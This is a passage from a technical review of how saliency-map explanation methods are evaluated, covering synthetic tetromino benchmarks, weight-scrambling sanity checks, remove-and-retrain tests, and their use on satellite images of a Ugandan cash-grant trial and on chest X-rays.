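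The three researchers applied sixteen explanation methods to three kinds of classifier. For comparison, they used four maps that don't depend on the classifier: two edge filters, random numbers and the picture itself. One of their scores is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the important pixels. Two tetrominoes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, and somewhat more once their edges are softened, so a map of random numbers has at least an eighth of its importance there. Popular methods often did not do significantly better than random numbers or edge filters. These methods also gave importance to pixels with no statistical relation to the class, and their maps could differ vastly between architectures.

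The main results are for Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, but plain gradients have the same problem. One of the three classifiers is a logistic regression, whose gradient has the same pattern as its weights, so any suppressor pixel with a non-zero weight appears on the map.

In an earlier benchmark with linear problems, Wilming et al. (2022) got the best results from activation patterns, which relate each pixel separately to the model's output. This is the remedy that Haufe and colleagues recommend for linear models. In its linear form it fails on the problem with two shapes. Write $a$ and $b$ for the brightness of the T and the L, each either +1 or −1. The score $f = -ab$ is then positive exactly for the second class, and

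$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = -b, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(a, f) = -\mathbb{E}[a^2 b] = -\mathbb{E}[b] = 0.$$

The covariance does not show the T at all, although the class depends on it, while the gradient shows it in every picture. The gradient at the T always has magnitude 1, but its sign depends on the other shape, so a directional map of the T alone is not evidence for or against a class.

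The main weakness of the benchmark is its definition of importance. Clark and colleagues concede that a model may use only some of the tetromino pixels, and they chose scores that penalize such omissions less. But the scores do penalize a map for assigning importance to suppressor pixels, even if the network subtracts those pixels. A gradient map that describes the network correctly can therefore fail, because the benchmark tests maps against the data rather than the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) still uses these tetrominoes, together with brain scans containing artificial lesions, which have more irregular shapes and a realistic anatomical background.

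### Planting a treatment effect

Xiao, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis*, planted features in real images to imitate a randomised trial. They distinguish a prognostic feature, which predicts a person's outcome with or without treatment, from a predictive feature, which predicts how much the treatment changes the outcome. They generated the outcomes as

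$$Y = b_{\text{prog}}\,x_{\text{prog}} + b_{\text{pred}}\,x_{\text{pred}}\,T,$$

where $T$ is 1 for treated cases and 0 for the rest. Subtracting the outcome at $T = 0$ from the outcome at $T = 1$ leaves $b_{\text{pred}}\,x_{\text{pred}}$. A correct map of the predicted treatment effect should therefore show the predictive feature and ignore the prognostic one.

The images were coloured digits, birds, skin lesions and lung tumours. In the bird photographs, for example, a bill longer than the head was the predictive feature and white plumage was the prognostic one. A second set of experiments swapped the two roles. The network had one output for the untreated outcome and one for the treated outcome, and the difference between them was the predicted treatment effect.

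For the digits, the maps highlighted the colour channels that mattered and showed only noise in the irrelevant blue channel. For a bird with a long bill, the effect map highlighted the head but not the body or wings. Other maps were much less convincing. Xiao and colleagues report effect maps that were positive overall for three of four further birds in the supplement, although only one of the four had a long bill. Only one of the further skin lesions had a map that probably located the predictive feature correctly. In the tumour scans, much of the importance lay outside the tumour, and one map highlighted an area above it, which the researchers call a likely error.

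A map may miss a planted feature because the network did not learn it, so Xiao and colleagues also tested the predicted effects with a regression that does not involve maps. The regression gives the ratio of how strongly a prediction is related to the treatment effect to how strongly it is related to the outcome in general. For birds with a planted treatment effect weaker than the prognostic one, this ratio was typically 5 to 10 times as high as for an ordinary network that did not separate the two effects. The bird network had therefore learned something about the bill, even though its maps were hard to read.

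The researchers judged the maps only by eye, and none was a plain gradient map. For the digits, they used a version of Integrated Gradients with many baselines. For the other images, they used guided Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. They also point out a problem that would affect plain gradients too. In the tumour scans, the predictive and prognostic features were the tumour's shape and its brightness. Both belong to the same pixels, so a map that correctly highlights the tumour does not show which of the two predicts the treatment effect.

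### Scrambled weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network's weights are scrambled. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers in steps, starting at the output and working back to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. Inception v3, a large network for photographs, took 17 steps.

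Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. The treatment-effect experiments used guided Grad-CAM for most of their maps, so those maps may partly reflect outlines in the picture.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of scrambling the weights, but the signs of the map's values became random almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values measured from a black baseline, so even random gradients produce a map that shows the shape of a white digit on a black background.

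In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new pictures. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a digit, which a reader could mistake for a sensible explanation.

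Plain gradients passed both tests, but they can also draw outlines without any learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows this for a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter $w$ at every position, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. Write $a_p = 1$ if the result at position $p$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The derivative at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d},$$

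where $d$ runs over the nine positions in the filter. In a uniform area, the nine values of $a$ are all the same, so the derivative is constant. Near an edge, some are 1 and others 0, and the derivative changes. The edge is visible on the map even if $w$ is random. An outline on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the object.

### Objections to the scrambling test

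Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network responds mainly to it. The maps of the trained and untrained networks may then look alike because both correctly highlight the digit.

They designed tasks that avoid this coincidence. In one, each picture could contain a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, appeared together, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both objects. This is encouraging for plain gradients,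 because the researchers knew which object was relevant, having planted it themselves. But they compared the maps by eye, and a map only had to highlight the right one of two objects, which is much less demanding than the tetromino benchmark.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in the scoring. Structural similarity, one of the measures used to compare the maps, contains the factor

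$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance near zero. With variances of 0.05 and $C = 0.0009$, the factor is about 0.009. A method that returned random numbers and ignored the network would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

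Scrambling from the top also leaves more of the network intact than it seems to. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the picture and weakly to others, and random weights above them tend to preserve this difference. Suppose a random unit receives ten strong signals and ten that are a tenth as strong. If the strong signals have a positive total, there is only about a 3% chance that the weak signals' total exceeds it. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, part of the original computation also survives. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same.

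In a separate experiment, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it does poorly on the test with scrambled weights. The two results are compatible because networks rely heavily on edges, so a method that marks edges can find pixels that matter without being sensitive to the details of a particular network.

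Binder and colleagues recommend using the scrambling test only to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Passing the test also doesn't protect a method against tampering, since people can alter a network's saliency maps without altering its predictions.

### Averaged maps in the revised test

If noise helps a method pass, averaging should make its score worse. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture, before and after scrambling the network's weights, starting with the layers nearest the image. The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad became much more similar to their scrambled versions, while those from guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network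 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so noise explains only a small part of that gap.

Averaging over draws of the weights also removes noise, so it probably has the same effect. An averaged map could then score worse than a single-draw map, even though it is the better estimate. A fair comparison would use the same number of draws for every map, both before and after scrambling.

Hedström and colleagues also propose a test that does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram and measures its relative increase after complete scrambling:

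$$q = \frac{\xi_{\text{scrambled}} - \xi_{\text{original}}}{\xi_{\text{original}}}.$$

If 90% of the original values are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If scrambling spreads the values evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is about 3.3. Noise in the original map no longer helps, because it raises the starting entropy. But a histogram doesn't record location, so $q$ would be zero if scrambling moved every bright pixel without changing the distribution of values.

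### Scrambled vision transformers

The test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new vision transformer and finds little similarity between the maps before and after the weights are scrambled. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The low similarity doesn't establish this, because random noise would also have produced it.

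*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares several explanation methods on a vision transformer for medical images. Completely scrambling the model's weights changed the Integrated Gradients maps most, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 between the old and new maps. Gradient attention rollout, which combines gradients with the flow of information between patches, had a similarity of almost 1, although its ranking of the patches changed. The model's built-in map had a similarity of 0.96, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches before and after scrambling was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

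A high cosine similarity means little for maps without negative values, such as magnitude maps. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, because all their values are positive. Rank correlation or the overlap between the brightest pixels is a better measure for magnitude maps. *qZACH-ViT* also reports that gradient attention rollout on a transformer did well when the researchers perturbed the image, but they treat this result with caution because the method did badly on the scrambling test. Binder and colleagues had found the same conflict between the two tests for guided backpropagation in convolutional networks.

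### Scrambling and the spread between draws

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) extended both tests to maps of the standard deviation between draws. The reasoning is that a network with random weights, or one trained on random labels, has lost information, so its explanations should become more uncertain.

The test applied guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients to a small image network with dropout. The table gives the structural similarity between maps from networks trained on true labels and on shuffled labels. A value of 1 would mean that shuffling the labels made no difference to the maps.

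| Method | Map of the mean | Map of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The two researchers count all four results as passes. This is generous for the standard deviation of Integrated Gradients, since a similarity of 0.89 means that the uncertainty map looks much the same whether the network learned real or nonsense labels. The researchers said they expected the uncertainty to rise, but a lower similarity shows only that a map changed. In their example with scrambled weights, the standard deviation map for Integrated Gradients became almost blank, which suggests that the uncertainty fell.

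The expectation itself is doubtful, because the standard deviation depends on the size of the gradients. If scrambling makes every draw's gradient ten times smaller, the standard deviation also becomes ten times smaller, even though the draws disagree as much as before relative to the mean. The signal-to-noise ratio would not change in this case.

They measured the change in uncertainty directly on a table of house prices. Deep ensembles passed both tests with guided backpropagation and with LIME. DropConnect failed all of them, and the other kinds of draws gave inconsistent results. With flipout, the uncertainty fell as more layers were scrambled. These results favour separately trained networks over draws from one network, but they come from a network with only a few dozen units. The researchers did not test ensembles on images, or plain gradients on either data set.

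### Removed pixels

If a map ranks pixels correctly, removing the top ones should reduce accuracy most. But the network was not trained on images with missing pixels, and this alone can reduce its accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there.

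Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test picture and trains new networks from scratch. The researchers removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each combination of method and percentage. A good ranking leads to low accuracy. The table gives the accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed for two sets of photographs, one of food and one of birds.

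| Ranking | Food | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Plain gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Plain gradients did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, and SmoothGrad did worse than plain gradients. New networks trained on images without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were almost as accurate as networks trained on intact images. Squaring the gradients of the 15 noisy copies before averaging them moved SmoothGrad from the worst ranking to one of the best.

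The sign of the derivative explains part of the gain. The test removes the pixels with the highest values first, so a pixel with a large negative derivative is removed last, even though the output depends on it strongly. Squaring the values moves such a pixel to the top of the ranking. But squaring a single map improved every method to only slightly better than random, so the gain must also have another cause.

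Averaging the squares can also change how pixels rank. Suppose a pixel has derivatives of 0.5, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.4 in four noisy copies, and another has 0.1 in all four. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 0.1, while the averages of the squares are 0.205 and 0.01, so the order reverses. The average of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance, and Hooker and colleagues found that for many pictures the mean was small by comparison. This explains why VarGrad, which ranks pixels by the variance alone, does about as well. The successful rankings therefore mostly reflect how much the derivative varies when the picture changes, and depend little on its average. Hooker and colleagues leave open why this works so well.

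### What retraining measures

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar pictures but changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial example that has 16 inputs, of which only the first four are related to the target. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly even when they removed the 12 unrelated inputs first. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. The researchers conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly given a bad ranking a good score.

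But all 16 inputs share a strong source of noise, so the 12 unrelated inputs are suppressor variables. The original model depended on them to cancel the noise. The retrained model could cancel it using differences among the four remaining inputs. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the target is left in the data, not how much the original network relied on the removed pixels. It can also miss informative pixels that have duplicates, because accuracy does not fall until all the copies are gone.

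The test also favours blurry maps. A new network can often infer removed pixels from their neighbours if they are scattered, but not if they form one large hole over the object. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful rankings tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the picture. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) smoothed its own map to test this, and the map's score rose to the level of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Some of the large gain from squaring may therefore come from the shape of the holes. Huang and Liu add that retraining introduces new uncertainty from the choice of training settings.

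These experiments averaged over noisy images, not over draws of the weights, so they provide only indirect evidence about maps of predictive uncertainty. Their main comparison also leaves out the magnitude of the averaged gradient, the map Jerzak and colleagues use. If the results carry over, the root mean square across draws would probably do better in ROAR than the magnitude of the mean, because it is also large at pixels where the gradient varies across draws. It would then be better for locating informative pixels, but not for describing the averaged prediction.

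## Use on satellite images: a cash-grant experiment in Uganda

Jerzak and colleagues drew their averaged maps to learn why a grant programme helped people more in some places than in others. In 2008, the Ugandan government invited young adults in the north of the country to form teams and write business plans. After screening the teams, it randomly chose which would receive a one-time grant of about $7,500, often more than a team's combined annual earnings. Most applicants were farmers with about eight years of schooling who earned less than a dollar a day and worked less than twelve hours a week. The outcome was a score for the hours each person worked in skilled trades during one week two years after the grants.

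The trial assigned grants at random, so the difference in average outcome between people who got a grant and people who didn't estimates the grant's average effect. The same comparison within a group of similar places estimates the effect in those places. The trial's survey covered personal characteristics such as gender and education, but not neighbourhood history or geography. Satellite images can supply some of this information for almost any place on Earth.

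The researchers looked up each village's location in OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and tried Google's geocoding service if that failed. If neither worked, they used the centre of the geographic unit. Around each point they cut out a square Landsat image 5 kilometres wide, with green, near-infrared and short-wave infrared bands. At 14.25 metres per pixel, the resolution of the group's Nigeria images, each image would be about 350 pixels wide and contain roughly 370,000 numbers across the three bands.

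### Sorting places by treatment effect

The model contains two Bayesian convolutional networks that take the image $m$ of an area as input. The first predicts $b(m)$, the outcome a person there would have without a grant. The second gives the probability $P_k(m)$ that the area belongs to cluster $k$. Each cluster has its own average grant effect $\mu_k$ and its own spread of effects. A person in cluster $k$ who receives a grant has an expected outcome of $b(m) + \mu_k$.

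Training fits the two networks and the cluster effects together. Two areas therefore tend to share a cluster if grants seemed to work about equally well in both, whether or not they look alike. The sample was small, so the researchers kept the networks small. Each of the four convolutional layers applies 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and an extra step then compresses the 32 results to three. By a rough count, the convolutional part of each network has 10,000 weights, compared with 79,000 without the compression.

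The researchers settled on two clusters because the cluster probabilities became highly correlated when they added more. They also wanted a summary short enough to explain to policymakers. Having only two clusters makes the maps easier to interpret as well. The expected effect for an image is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid m] = \mu_1 P_1(m) + \mu_2 P_2(m) = \mu_1 + (\mu_2 - \mu_1)\,P_2(m),$$

and its derivative with respect to any pixel value $x$ is

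$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid m]}{\partial x} = (\mu_2 - \mu_1)\,\frac{\partial P_2}{\partial x}.$$

The directional map for the cluster with the larger effect therefore has the same pattern as a map of the predicted effect. A positive value means brightening the pixel raises the predicted benefit of a grant. The two patterns still match exactly after averaging over draws if the posterior treats the cluster effects and the network weights as independent.

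### Clustering inside the model or afterwards

A more common approach predicts each person's outcome with and without a grant, subtracts one prediction from the other, and then groups the places by predicted effect. Jerzak and colleagues used this approach as their baseline, with k-means to form the groups. K-means assigns each place to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

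The paper raises two objections to clustering after prediction. An error in either predicted outcome can put two similar images in different clusters. It is also hard to work out how the image affects the cluster, because k-means solves a second optimization problem, through which gradients "may not be efficiently traced". For example, if the centres are at 0.1 and 0.5, a place with a predicted effect below 0.30 belongs to the first cluster and one above 0.30 to the second. The label changes only at 0.30, so its derivative is zero everywhere else. Changing an image that was used to find the centres also moves the centres a little, and an exact derivative would have to include that movement.

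This objection applies to the cluster labels but not to the predicted effect, which is the difference between two network outputs. That difference is differentiable, so one backward pass gives its map. An analyst could also hold the cluster centres fixed and give each place a smooth probability of belonging to each cluster. The joint model has the advantage that its maps are computed from the same cluster probabilities that the researchers report. Each draw of the weights gives a different probability for an image, and the researchers rank images by the posterior mean, so the posterior mean is the right quantity to differentiate.

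### Effects, probabilities and uncertainty

The grants' effects differed substantially between the two clusters. Jerzak and colleagues report smaller effects in places with harsher terrain and less developed transport networks, which they locate in the mountainous north. They consider this plausible because skilled trades tend to do well where transport is good.

The correlations in the paper's appendix only partly fit this description. Among the trial's participants, the probability of cluster 1 has a correlation of −0.40 with latitude and −0.27 with living in an urban area. The two cluster probabilities add up to 1, so the correlations for cluster 2 are the same size with the opposite sign. Places in cluster 1 therefore tend to be further south and more rural than those in cluster 2. Whichever cluster has the smaller effect, one of the two correlations does not fit a description of its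 places as remote and northern. The correlations don't contradict the verbal summary, because they are modest and urban status is not a measure of roads or slopes, but they are a reason to treat it with caution.

The clusters are almost unrelated to the personal characteristics in the survey. The correlations with gender and with a score for human capital are both about 0.01 in size. The researchers also estimated treatment effects from survey variables alone, with a method based on decision trees. These estimates had a correlation of 0.03 with the log-odds of cluster 2. The correlation rose to 0.20 when the researchers added each person's district to the variables.

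To test whether the images merely stand in for survey variables, the researchers removed the part of the outcome that a linear regression could predict from the grant, gender, human capital and business capital, including interactions with the grant, then refitted the image model. The new cluster probabilities correlated at 0.85 with the original ones. This is good evidence that these survey variables do not account for the clusters, but much weaker evidence that the clusters are real, because both fits used the same people and images. If the survey variables explain little of the outcome, removing their contribution leaves most of the noise, and a model that had fitted the noise would find nearly the same clusters.

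The researchers also predicted cluster probabilities for the rest of Uganda, assuming that the places in the trial did not differ systematically from other places with similar images. The scale on their map of the posterior mean runs from 0.2 to 0.8 in its marked values. The highest value marked on their map of uncertainty is a standard deviation of 0.15. If the mean is 0.6, that is large enough for many draws to favour the other cluster. Three of the five trial images with the most uncertain probabilities lie within about 6 kilometres of one another, so some of the images overlap and the five are not independent examples.

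These standard deviations measure uncertainty in the cluster probabilities, not in the saliency maps. To judge how uncertain the maps are, a reader would need the standard deviation of the derivatives, which could be computed from the same draws.

### How good the maps are as evidence

The published figure shows both kinds of map for six images, the three most likely to belong to each cluster. The researchers made the link to terrain and transport by eye. They did not measure how much of either map falls on roads or slopes, or compare maps from separately trained networks. Three images can also share many features by chance. Measuring road length and steepness in every square and relating both to the cluster probability would test the explanation much more directly than the maps do.

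Comparing the maps' brightness between clusters is also risky. One plot in the appendix shows the log-odds of cluster 2 on a scale marked from −1 to 6, or probabilities from 0.27 to 0.998. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.197 at the lower end and 0.0025 at the upper end. If the images in the figure come from near these two ends, a pixel with the same effect on the log-odds would be about 80 times fainter for cluster 2.

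A simulation could have tested the maps, because the researchers planted the pattern that determined the treatment effect. They moved a small filter $w$ across real Landsat images and based each image's effect on its best match with the filter:

$$H = \max_p \sum_d w_d\, x_{p+d}.$$

Here $p$ is a position in the image and $d$ runs over the cells of the filter. Let $p^*$ be the position of the best match. The derivative is then

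$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_q} = \begin{cases} w_{q-p^*} & \text{if pixel } q \text{ is in the best-matching patch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The further steps that turned $H$ into a treatment effect rescale this map without changing its pattern. A correct map therefore shows a copy of the filter at one spot and nothing elsewhere. The researchers could have measured how much of each model's map fell on that spot, but they scored only the recovery of the effect clusters:

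$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \min_{z'} \left(\hat\tau_z - \tau_{z'}\right)^2}{\sum_z \left(\tau_z - \bar\tau\right)^2},$$

where $\hat\tau_z$ are the estimated cluster effects, $\tau_z$ the true ones and $\bar\tau$ the mean of the true ones. If the true effects are 2 and 4 and the estimates are 2.2 and 3.6, the score is 0.90. The joint model with one effect distribution per cluster did best across the range of noise levels, while clustering after prediction had some trouble when the noise was high.

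As printed, this formula can give a perfect score to a model that has found no difference between the clusters. If both estimates are 4, each matches a true effect exactly and the score is 1. The accompanying text instead describes matching each true effect to the nearest estimate, which would give a score of −1 in this case. Neither version checks whether the right images are in each cluster, and a good score on either is not evidence that the maps are correct.

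### Draws, units and village locations

Jerzak and colleagues approximate the average in their maps by Monte Carlo, but they state the number of draws only for training, where they use five per step. The documentation of *causalimages*, the R package for the method, does not give a number for the maps either. In the package's introductory paper, the AI and Global Development Lab uses two draws per training step in its example, and the tutorial mentioned earlier uses ten.

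The number of draws matters most for the magnitude map, where sampling noise brightens pixels that should be dark. At a pixel with no effect on the averaged prediction, this noise is typically about 4.5 times as bright with five independent draws as with 100. If the maps used as few draws as training did, part of their faint background could be noise.

The units of the derivatives are also uncertain. The AI and Global Development Lab's older tutorial turns on an option called channelNormalize, so the derivatives may be per standard deviation of each band instead of per unit of reflectance. The choice of units can change the sign of a directional map.

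Users of the package can replace the trained convolutional network with a faster option, which compares the image with a large set of small random patterns and learns only from the results. The package also draws saliency maps for this option, but a visible road or river bank on them is especially weak evidence of what the model has learned, because random filters can make edges visible on a gradient map without any learning. In a later version of its instructions, the AI and Global Development Lab advises users whose cluster probabilities are all close to 0 or 1 to train for longer, simplify the network or use more draws in training. This could also improve the maps, since the gradient of a probability approaches zero as the probability nears 0 or 1.

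Errors in the village locations affect every part of the analysis. Jerzak and colleagues expect these errors to add random noise and pull the estimated differences between places towards zero, which would make their findings conservative. But the errors may not be random. Small, remote settlements are probably harder to find in a map database, and a square at the centre of the geographic unit may show a more developed area than where the participants live. In their paper on aid in Africa, Jerzak and colleagues warn of bias if disadvantaged places are less likely to have a known location.

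### Aid programmes without random assignment

The paper on aid deals with programmes whose organisers chose where to work. Villages that received aid may have been poorer from the start, so a plain comparison with other villages would mix the effect of aid with earlier differences. Jerzak and colleagues use satellite images to predict each village's probability of receiving aid. They then weight each aided village by the inverse of that probability, and each unaided village by the inverse of its probability of not receiving aid. A village that received aid despite a predicted probability of 0.2 counts five times. The method removes the bias only if the images contain all the relevant information about the earlier differences.

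Their map for this model is the magnitude map of a single predicted probability, the probability of receiving aid. They do not average over draws, so the map describes one fitted model and has no sampling noise, but it also leaves out the uncertainty about which model the data support. The experiments with retrained networks suggest that another training run could produce quite a different map.

The Uganda maps show which pixels affect the predicted benefit of a grant, while the aid maps show which pixels affect the prediction of where aid went. A feature that predicts where aid went biases the comparison between aided and unaided places only if it is also related to the outcome. Suppose an agency prefers villages near a main road, but the road is otherwise unrelated to wealth. The road could be bright on the map even though adjusting for it removes no bias. Because the map has no sign, it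 also would not show whether the agency favoured or avoided such villages.

### A reanalysis without pixel maps

In June 2026, a different team, Cadei, Otchere and colleagues, revisited the Uganda trial in *From Tokens to Policy*. They credit the earlier study with finding a preliminary signal in the images but list several weaknesses. The study divided all places into just two groups, and a single comparison between two groups probably mixes the effects of several separate causes. Its images also had only three bands and were about seven years older than the programme.

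These criticisms are mostly fair. The package's example code reads Uganda images from a folder labelled 2000, which fits the point about the images' age, and roads and settlements can change a lot in seven years. However, the new team describes the earlier method as clustering images and then comparing the effects between groups. This leaves out the model's main feature, its use of the trial's outcomes to form the clusters.

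Their most important objection is that some features directly change how well a programme works, while others merely accompany those features. In their example, grants work better where there is a market, and places with markets also tend to have more roads. Road density would then predict the effect of a grant, but building a road to a place without a market would not make grants work better there. The same problem applies to the earlier study's remark about transport networks, and no saliency map could solve it, because the map shows only how the prediction responds to the image.

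Cadei and colleagues replaced the pixel maps with a list of candidate features. They passed Landsat images from 2005 to 2007 through Prithvi-EO, a large model pretrained on satellite data. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on images from across Uganda that did not include the trial sites. This network re-expresses Prithvi-EO's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. The autoencoder's features, the survey variables, and standard vegetation and water indices made up 170 candidates in total.

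Their selection procedure, NEXIS, starts with an empty list and works in two stages:

1. It adds the candidate that best explains the remaining differences in treatment effect, given the features already on the list. The candidate's p-value must be below a threshold $\alpha$ divided by the number of remaining candidates. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 170 candidates, the first limit would be about 0.0003.
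2. When no more candidates qualify, it tests each selected feature again alongside every possible subset of the others, and drops any feature that fails even one of these tests.

Testing each of the 170 candidates separately, without correction for multiple tests, would have selected far more of them, with 71 passing for skilled employment and 45 for business assets. The researchers regard most of these as stand-ins for a few direct causes.

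For skilled employment, NEXIS kept two ethnolinguistic groups, each made up of districts that share a main language, and one landscape feature, the unevenness of the vegetation. Grants had smaller effects in the Karamojong districts and larger effects in the group labelled Pallisa. The researchers suggest that access to markets after the region's armed conflict explains the difference. The earlier study gave a similar explanation about poorly connected places, but in both studies the researchers proposed their explanation after seeing the results. For business assets, NEXIS kept only the greenness of the vegetation, with larger effects in greener areas. It selected no individual characteristic, such as age or sex, for either outcome.

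The paper also discusses three weaker candidates that failed the second stage, including the presence of a year-round river. Its opening figure presents the river as a possible new influence on anti-poverty programmes, which gives it more prominence than its test result justifies.

Cadei and colleagues write that the earlier approach could not have found any of their environmental features. For greenness, this seems too strong. The usual index compares near-infrared with red light, and the earlier images had no red band, but a network can compute a similar index from near-infrared brightness $n$ and green brightness $g$:

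$$G = \frac{n-g}{n+g}, \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial n} = \frac{2g}{(n+g)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial g} = \frac{-2n}{(n+g)^2}.$$

For a pixel of healthy vegetation with $n = 0.4$ and $g = 0.1$, the derivatives of the index with respect to $n$ and $g$ are 0.8 and −3.2. If the predicted effect of a grant rose with this index, the pixel's directional value would be negative (−2.4 times the strength of the relationship), although greener vegetation would raise the prediction. So even if the earlier network had learned this relationship, a reader of its directional map could easily have concluded the opposite.

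The new team's main test scores the explanation itself, which the earlier simulation did not do. The team used photographs of faces and made the treatment effect depend on whether the person wore a hat or glasses. With larger samples or effects, NEXIS got better at identifying the features for hats and glasses, while testing features one at a time selected more irrelevant ones. This is good evidence for the selection procedure, but hats and glasses are much easier to recognise than whatever makes a grant succeed in a village.

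The mathematical guarantee that NEXIS identifies causes also depends on strong assumptions. The measurements must contain everything that changes the treatment effect, the learned features must preserve that information, and each direct cause must have one feature that captures its link to all the others. Nobody can fully check these conditions for the Uganda trial, which had 535 teams, of which the reanalysis included 439. Cadei and colleagues call their findings hypotheses to test in the field, not established causes.

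The names of the satellite features are another source of error. An image-describing model named each feature by comparing the images where the feature was most active with those where it was least active. This automates a judgment that a person would otherwise make by eye, but the name can still be wrong or refer to something that merely occurs alongside the feature.

The team also applied NEXIS to a cash-transfer programme for poor households with young children in Ghana, where it selected seasonal waterways and dense forest but none of the 24 survey variables. The researchers suggest that farmers near seasonal water can invest the money in irrigated crops, and support this with images showing cropland expanding between 2015 and 2017. The guarantee for NEXIS requires transfers to be assigned at random, but the Ghana programme used an eligibility cut-off. The evaluation compared households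 on either side of it, so its causal conclusions need additional assumptions.

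## Use on medical images, and trials with human readers

A radiologist can outline a collapsed lung on an X-ray, so researchers can compare the area a saliency map highlights with the area where an expert sees disease. No one can draw such an outline for a model that predicts from satellite images whether a grant will succeed. Developers also propose showing the maps to doctors beside each prediction, so some researchers have tested whether the maps help people make better decisions.

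### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and the researchers used these outlines as the standard. Other radiologists outlined the same findings independently, which showed how closely one expert's outline matches another's. The researchers turned each heat map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. For a map's area $A$ and the standard's area $B$, they measured the overlap

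$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that do not touch. They also measured the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the standard outline. A map can do well on one score and badly on the other. In one X-ray the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest pixel was still a hit.

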